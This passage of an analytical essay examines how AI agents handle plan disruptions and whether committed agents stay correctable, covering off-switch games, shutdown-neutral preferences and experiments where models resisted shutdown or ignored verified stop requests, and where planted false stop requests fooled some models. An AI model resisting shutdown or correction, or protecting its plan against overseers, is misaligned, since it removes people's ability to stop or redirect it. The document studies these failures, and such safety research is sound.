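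Some failures produced an error message. Others were silent, meaning the tool returned an answer in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind could be temporary or permanent. Trying again would work after a temporary failure, but after a permanent one the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop.

Nine models took the test, first with ordinary instructions and then with a prompt warning them that tools might fail and suggesting what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate on the undisturbed tasks, 77 per cent, but tool failures reduced it sharply.

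| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no warning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, temporary | 49.00% | 75.50% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.00% | 39.50% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.00% | 25.25% |
| Average | 21.94% | 42.00% |

Other leading models did somewhat better without the warning but showed a similar drop. GPT-5.5 fell from 70 per cent to an average of 31.19 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.25 to 26.38.

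Agents did much better when a failure was temporary and they could repeat the step than when it was permanent and they had to re-plan. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81.44 per cent of temporary failures that came with an error message, but from only 38.12 per cent of permanent ones.

Silent failures resemble the biased coin because nothing forces the agent to stop. The low success rates suggest that a rule such as "reopen the plan when an instruction fails" would miss many of the cases where reopening matters most. The agent also needs a way to notice when a step that seemed to succeed has gone wrong.

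A language model's training data presumably includes a great deal about faulty software, but the model may not take that into account until a prompt mentions it. By Steele and Stefánsson's standard, the warning may have made the models aware of a possibility that their training data already covered in general terms. But Zhu and colleagues did not design their test to show this, and the prompt also described recovery strategies, so awareness may not explain the whole improvement.

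Larger models did not recover much better. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a general law, but the result gives little reason to expect recovery to improve as fast as performance on undisturbed tasks.

In all these tests, somebody chose every disruption in advance, or at least the process that generated it, which limits what the results show about unforeseen contingencies. Tileworld's experimenters set the rates at which holes appeared and vanished, Zhu and colleagues specified which tool would fail and what it would return, and Karmakar and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest disruptions for human annotators to choose from. An agent might not expect a cancelled flight, but it knows what one is and what to look for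 instead. The tests are therefore better evidence about unlikely events and forced re-planning than about awareness growth. They don't show what an agent would do if, like the player in the coin example, it unexpectedly had to decide whether to take a share in the operator's business.

### A model of when to repair

Yuan and colleagues offer practical advice for choosing between repair and re-planning, but no general rule. Tewari tries to derive a general rule in an unreviewed preprint dated November 2026. Tewari is the sole author and is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, which invests in artificial intelligence. The preprint contains no new experiments with agents.

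The rule uses a threshold for damage, which is separate from a threshold agent's required expected value. Let *d* be the share of the plan's actions that the agent must check again after a disruption, from 0 to 1. The agent can respond in three ways:

- Repairing yields *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − σ*n*δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*).
- Re-planning yields *V* − *c*<sub>P</sub> − σ*n*δ<sub>P</sub>.
- Abandoning the goal yields *W*.

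Here *V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse a repaired plan is. The two *c* terms are the costs of working out the revision. The plan has *n* actions, and the δ terms give the amount of change per action. The "stability price", σ, is the cost of each unit of change to people or other agents who were relying on the old plan.

Repairing a plan takes more effort and works less well as the damage increases, while the value of re-planning stays the same. So if re-planning is worth more than abandoning the goal, the best policy is usually to repair up to some level of damage and re-plan above it. If re-planning is worth less than abandoning the goal, the agent repairs minor damage and gives up once repair is also worth less than abandoning.

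In Tewari's baseline example, the plan has 30 actions and the best available plan is worth 40. If a disruption affects half the plan, repairing it loses 5.4 in total, about 2.6 from the repair itself and about 2.8 because the repaired plan is worth less than a new one. Re-planning loses 3, so it looks better by 2.4. But it makes 24 units of change to the plan, compared with 3.75 for repair. If each unit of change causes others a loss of at least 0.12, repair is better.

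The damage level at which the agent should switch depends on both costs. These figures follow from the baseline example:

| Cost of re-planning | Stability price | Repair if the damage is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (always re-plan) |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The last two rows illustrate the paper's claim that if planning takes no effort, a plan is worth keeping only because others rely on it. As language models make planning easier, Tewari expects agents to discard their plans after almost every disturbance unless their designers penalize them for the changes.

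That conclusion assumes that a new plan is always the best one available. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, re-planning sometimes failed, which gives an agent with an unreliable planner another reason to keep what works. Tewari also accepts that an agent might patch minor damage even when planning takes no effort, if the repair also takes none and fully restores the plan.

A threshold agent has another reason to keep its plan. Even if reconsidering took no time or effort, an agent that applied a fresh threshold after tails would still pay the avoidable fee of 2.

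The structure of a plan also affects how far the effects of a failure spread. In a plan of 20 actions where each depends on the one before, an agent must check 10.5 actions on average after a single random failure. If the plan consists of four independent chains of five actions, the average is 3, and if no action depends on another, it is 1. Tewari therefore expects re-planning to become the better choice sooner when actions form dependent chains. These numbers are upper estimates, because a substitute for the failed action may leave the later ones intact.

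Checking the extent of the damage may be worthwhile, but only if the result could change what the agent does. In the baseline example with a stability price of 0.25, suppose the damage is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Without checking, the agent does best to repair, which averages 32.7. If it checks first, it can repair at 0.1 and re-plan at 0.9, which averages 35.1, so the check is worth up to 2.4. If both levels were above 0.65, the agent would re-plan either way and gain nothing by checking.

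Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions. Because each revision takes effort, the agent may reasonably keep a slightly outdated plan that it would not choose if starting again, much as Bratman goes to the play although he would have chosen the concert. Repairs can also build up "patch debt", which makes the plan harder to work with until the agent does better to rebuild it. Tewari assumes in the model that each repair adds to this debt, but accepts that some repairs tidy up a plan.

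The evidence for the model is limited. Tewari tested the mathematics on thousands of randomly generated examples and found no violations, which supports the derivations but not the assumptions. Tewari also notes that the model's predictions broadly match the findings of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, but did not fit the model to either set of data. Many other models would also predict that repair preserves more of a plan and that re-planning does better after severe damage.

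### What a threshold agent would do with the choice

The damage threshold disappears if the agent only wants an acceptable result. In the baseline example, the stability price is 0.25 and the outside option is worth 20. Suppose any result worth at least 30 is acceptable. Re-planning is always acceptable, because it is worth 31 whatever the damage. Repair is acceptable as long as the damage is no more than about 0.70, so below that level the agent is indifferent between the two.

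This indifference can mean a large loss for anyone who cares which option the agent chooses. If the damage is only 0.1, repair is worth 39.2, so an agent that re-plans loses 8.2. An agent that breaks ties in favour of repair does much better. It keeps repairing slightly past 0.65, the damage level at which re-planning becomes the better choice, but it never loses more than 1, the difference between 31 and its threshold.

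The same tie-break works less well with a lower threshold. With a threshold of 24, repair is acceptable even when the disruption affects the entire plan, because repair is still worth 24.1. The agent would then never re-plan, and after the worst disruptions it would give up almost 7. An agent that is easier to satisfy can therefore be more rigid, because its plan has to deteriorate further before the agent has a reason to replace it.

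## Whether a committed agent can still be corrected

When an agent fails to notice that its plan has gone wrong, an overseer may notice and tell it to stop. A corrigible agent lets its overseers stop, correct or redirect it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses a definition from Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

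Most formal work covers only the simplest correction, an order to shut down. *Human Control* (2023) justifies this focus partly by arguing that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it is off. For an agent committed to a plan, an overseer's order is another event that the plan may or may not cover.

### Orders the plan covers, omits or forbids

Suppose the agent in the coin example has registered the 12. After tails, an overseer may tell it to leave without collecting anything, and the agent puts the chance of this at one in five.

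If the plan contains the instruction "leave if told to", being resolute helps correction. The plan is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 0) = 14.8, which is above the threshold of 10. But once the order comes, leaving yields nothing and staying yields 12. A naive agent that applies a fresh threshold will stay. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would stay, so it cannot choose the plan to leave if told to. A resolute agent can choose that plan and carry it out.

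However, the threshold rule gives the agent no reason to include the instruction, because a plan to ignore the overseer is worth 16 and also passes. The threshold agent could still choose to obey her, whereas an agent that maximised expected value would ignore her. With a threshold of 15, the threshold agent would ignore her too, because only the plan to ignore her would pass.

If a correction takes a form that the agent never conceived of, its commitment gives it no guidance. Suppose the overseer lets the agent stay but asks it to exchange the 12 for a voucher worth 9. With a fresh threshold of 10, the agent refuses because the voucher is worth less than that. With a carried-forward threshold of 0, keeping the 12 and taking the voucher are both acceptable, so the agent has no reason to agree or refuse. If the overseer instead asks it to value something other than money, the agent does not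 know which scale to apply its threshold to.

A resolute agent that plans to collect the 12 whatever the overseer says will resist correction. McClennen lets such an agent depart from its plan when it acquires new information about outcomes, and an order from the overseer may provide that information. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could be very harmful, so an agent that receives one should change its beliefs. But if the agent foresaw the order and allowed for what it would reveal, receiving it gives the agent no new reason to depart from the plan. An open-minded updateless agent would not reconsider either, because it reopens its policy only when it becomes aware of something new. Resolution is therefore most dangerous in an agent that thought about being corrected and planned to resist.

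An order can also conflict with an instruction that the agent wrote without thinking about overseers. Taken literally, "Collect the 12 on tails" still applies when the coin lands tails and somebody objects. A rigid agent would follow the instruction, but under McClennen's condition the agent would no longer be bound by it if the objection changed what the agent expected to happen.

### Whether the agent has its own reason to defer

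*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that tries to serve a human but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or defer and let her decide. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human knows the action's value, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, an informed overseer allows the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A robot that maximises expected value therefore defers. The 2016 paper shows that the robot's uncertainty, combined with a somewhat rational human, gives it a positive incentive to let her switch it off.

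None of the papers on the game discusses threshold agents, but the example is easy to extend to them.

| Threshold | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | act, switch off or defer |
| Above 0, up to 4 | act or defer |
| Above 4, up to 8 | defer |
| Above 8 | none |

Acting alone and deferring both meet a threshold of 4, so the agent has no reason of its own to defer. With a threshold of 6, it would defer. Lowering an agent's threshold can therefore remove its reason to accept oversight, even though designers might lower it to make the agent safer.

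Commitment can make this worse. Suppose the agent with a threshold of 4 commits itself to acting even if the overseer objects. This plan is worth 4, so it meets the threshold. The overseer then objects, which she does only when the action is worth −20. Under a fresh threshold, neither continuing (−20) nor stopping (0) is acceptable, so the agent does not rank them. The carried-forward threshold is (4 − 0.8 × 10)/0.2 = −20, which both options meet. The agent has the evidence Thorstad describes and knows it is about to do harm, but neither threshold gives it a reason to stop.

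A rule that breaks ties in favour of the overseer's request would solve this problem if it also applied when both options were unacceptable. It would not help in the coin example if the agent set a new threshold after tails, because staying for the 12 would meet that threshold and leaving with nothing would not, so there would be no tie to break.

Deferring is also worth less when the overseer makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*. If she is wrong one time in three, deferring is worth 4, no more than acting alone. For an agent with a threshold of 6, deferring meets the threshold only if she is wrong at most one time in six. Above that rate, none of the agent's options meets it.

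*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch if its human overseer is fully rational, but that if her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Suppose the robot is sure that an action is worth +10, and the overseer wrongly stops one good action in ten. Deferring to her is then worth 9 and acting alone is worth 10, so a maximiser bypasses her. A threshold agent whose threshold is 9 or lower has no reason to bypass her, but it has no reason to defer to her either.

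The overseer may also know less than the agent, and so may stop an action that the agent knows to be good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how this private information can give an AI assistant an incentive to avoid shutdown. A resolute agent that had committed to deferring would still defer after learning something in private, whereas an agent that decided afresh might not.

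*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the human's message. The robot can then defer to the instruction, block its own shutdown or shut itself down. Another approach also uses incomplete preferences, but it is meant to remove the agent's reasons for resisting shutdown rather than give it a reason to defer.

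### Petersen's rule and the shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for preferences that would keep an agent useful but willing to shut down. He had proved that agents with ordinary preferences will tend to interfere with their own shutdown buttons. In Thorstad's summary, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will press the button itself.

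The theorem does not strictly apply to a resolute threshold agent. It assumes that agents choose by predicting their later choices, as sophisticated agents do. It also assumes that an agent indifferent between two prizes is indifferent between gambles that differ only in which of those prizes they offer. An agent with a threshold of 10 violates the second assumption because it is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 1,000, but rejects an even chance of 10 or nothing and accepts an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. Such an agent is still not necessarily safe, because it may adopt a plan that protects the button.

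Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he illustrates the idea with ice cream. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while always choosing mint with chips over plain mint. If this person valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, adding the chips would make the mint better than pistachio. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference between an early shutdown and a late one in the same way, so that no improvement to either makes the agent prefer it.

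Such gaps can let an agent make itself worse off. A person with mint chocolate chip might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a flavor they like less than the one they started with.

Sami Petersen proposed a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to prevent this. At each point, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From those that remain, it also discards a plan if it preferred another of them at an earlier point. The ice cream customer may take the pistachio but may not then move on to plain mint, because they could have kept the chocolate chips, whereas a customer who started with pistachio could still take the mint. The rule never makes the agent act against its present preferences.

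Petersen proves that the rule protects both naive and sophisticated agents, but his proofs for risky choices assume that the agent ranks plans the same way throughout, which a threshold agent does not. In the coin example, the rule would not stop an agent with a fresh threshold from paying the avoidable fee after tails.

Petersen also considers whether the rule would gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the customer chooses pistachio over mint chocolate chip, and only then discovers that the shop will exchange the pistachio for plain mint. An extended version of the rule makes the customer refuse, as if they preferred pistachio to mint. Petersen proves that such discoveries cannot fill every gap. If a decision involves no chance events and the agent's preferences meet some conditions, the choice between the best options of each incomparable kind stays arbitrary.

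### The objection that the agent will protect its plan

A critic in the discussion of Petersen's post argued that this is not enough for shutdown. Suppose one plan leads to someone pressing the shutdown button and another leads to nobody pressing it, and the agent cannot rank them. The agent picks one at the start, perhaps at random. It may then act to secure that plan's outcome, which could mean stopping its operators from pressing the button.

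Petersen agreed that the rule alone does not make an agent willing to shut down, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal had to do this. He thought that having several acceptable plans at the start matters because an agent that does not mind which one it gets has no reason to make one more likely. The critic replied that the important question is whether the agent will ever use resources to influence the shutdown button, not which plans it could have chosen beforehand.

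Another commenter gave a case in which the agent starts with A, can exchange it for B, and then exchange B for A+. It prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. The rule excludes staying with A, so the agent always makes the first exchange. If somebody presses the button in B but not in A, the agent has influenced whether the button is pressed. Petersen answered that the agent may still stop at B or go on to A+, so the rule requires neither. That is correct, but the rule still forces the first exchange. At the time, Petersen had not worked out how the rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's proposal.

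Thornley's 2025 paper has a better answer, although it also relies on agents "making a plan and sticking to it", which he says lets them avoid being exploited through their incomplete preferences. To keep such agents from protecting their plans, he adds a condition called Neutrality, under which an agent never gives anything up to make shutdown more likely to come earlier or later.

He argues that competent agents never face a choice between definite shutdown times, because whatever they do, they give every possible time some positive probability. An agent that gave a shutdown time zero probability could never correct this by ordinary learning. The agent is therefore like a customer who gets a flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours has no reason to bribe the seller to make one more likely.

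Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips. By resisting shutdown, it gives up one paperclip but becomes more likely to survive for a second period, in which it can make two more.

| Choice | Total if shutdown follows one period | Total if shutdown follows two periods | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
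| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it always allows shutdown. If guarding the shutdown button took any resources, a plan to guard it would fail the same test, and a neutral agent would not adopt it.

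A threshold does not have this effect. At a threshold of 1, the agent finds both choices acceptable and may resist, and at 1.5 it finds only resisting acceptable.

Neutrality also helps when a shutdown comes in an unexpected form. The agent does not have to foresee how its overseers will stop it, as long as it assigns some probability to stopping at that time. But an order to change its goal may not affect how long it runs, and Neutrality then gives it no reason to comply. Thornley acknowledges that corrigibility includes more than shutdown, but limits his proposal to shutdown.

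The proposal has other exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make far more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley expects such resistance either to be accidental or to use few resources and be easy to see. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that such agents might create other agents that resist, though they would not spend resources on hiding that.

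In *Towards shutdownable agents*, researchers trained two small language models to choose at random between short and long runs while still choosing the best run of each length. They then gave the models 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each shutdown time. Training cut the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. These reductions are large but fall far short of Thornley's condition, which requires that an agent never influence shutdown in such cases. Each prompt offered a single choice between described options, so the results do not show what a model would do after committing to a plan.

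Thorstad objects that neutral agents are less useful. In his example, an agent collecting coins can press a button to extend a two-step game to five steps. A neutral agent randomises between the two lengths, however many coins it could collect in the longer game. The designer therefore gives up more value the more useful a long run would be.

### Filling the gaps from outside

Neutrality may keep an agent from resisting a shutdown, but it does not help the agent work out what an overseer wants when she asks for something the plan left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this kind of problem to the incompleteness of contracts, which economists and legal scholars have studied. An employer cannot write down what an employee should do in every situation. Similarly, the reward that a designer specifies for an AI system may differ from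 what people value.

The ideal would be a contract that settles what to do in every contingency, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a "complete contingent contract". A plan made in advance for a complete decision tree would be such a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. Incomplete contracts can still work because a wider structure outside the written terms supports them. For example, a builder who finds a gas leak knows that he should stop drilling even if his contract doesn't mention gas leaks.

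Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into AI systems that can connect incomplete instructions to this outside structure, as people do. If they are right, an agent cannot fill every gap by studying its plan more closely. When the operator offers a share in his business, the agent needs to find out what the people it works for would want, by asking them or drawing on norms they share.

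The argument supports correction most clearly where the plan gives no instruction. It offers less support when an order contradicts an explicit instruction, because filling a gap in a contract is different from overruling one of its terms. The agent must also recognise the gap. An agent with a biased coin, for example, has an instruction it can follow and may see no reason to ask.

### A general override clause

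The simplest way to cover all these cases is to add a clause to the plan from the start: "If an authorised overseer tells you to stop or change course, do so, whatever the rest of the plan says." The agent then already has an instruction that covers unforeseen orders and orders that contradict the rest of the plan. A resolute agent obeys them because obeying is part of its commitment. The clause gives a fixed plan much of the flexibility it would otherwise lack, without requiring the agent to imagine every correction beforehand.

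Thorstad reports an experiment that bears on how firmly designers need to word such a clause. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. With one, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others. In a separate study, a DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These models were following instructions to finish a task, not keeping to a plan they had made in advance, so the experiments do not test whether commitment makes an agent resist.

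The clause also lets whoever controls the channel control the agent. In the off-switch example, suppose an impostor controls the channel with probability *r* and always gives the wrong answer. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12*r*, so at a probability of one third the agent would do as well by acting alone. The loss could be much greater if the impostor can also give new orders, because they could then make the agent do things that were never in its plan, as well as block its good actions. Limiting the clause to stopping the agent would reduce this danger, but it would leave less flexibility when stopping halfway is itself harmful.

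*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey real orders to stop and whether false ones can fool them. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on software and computer tasks, then asked seven models to continue from that point. In the main test, a model could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time in one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent in another and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with software developers.

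The researchers also ran tests in which the models had no way to check whether a request was genuine. On the command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed only 4 per cent of genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 false requests planted in files and other data. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the false requests but disobeyed 47.5 per cent of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both, disobeying 6.7 per cent of genuine requests and stopping for 5 of the 32 false ones. But for most of the models, obeying more of the genuine requests went with stopping for more of the false ones.

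A signature check helps with this trade-off. On the same tasks, Qwen disobeyed 11.7 per cent of genuine requests when it could check them. But some models carried on even after the check had confirmed that a request was genuine, and these cases made up 60.8 per cent of the disobedient responses in the developer conversations. In some responses, the models gave unfinished work as the reason, which resembles attachment to a plan. But this experiment does not test commitment to a plan made in advance either, because Biyani and colleagues did not have the models choose one, and the recorded work may not have been the model's own.

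A signature proves only that someone used the right key. If an outsider steals the key, a resolute agent with an override clause will carry out the outsider's orders as faithfully as the overseer's.
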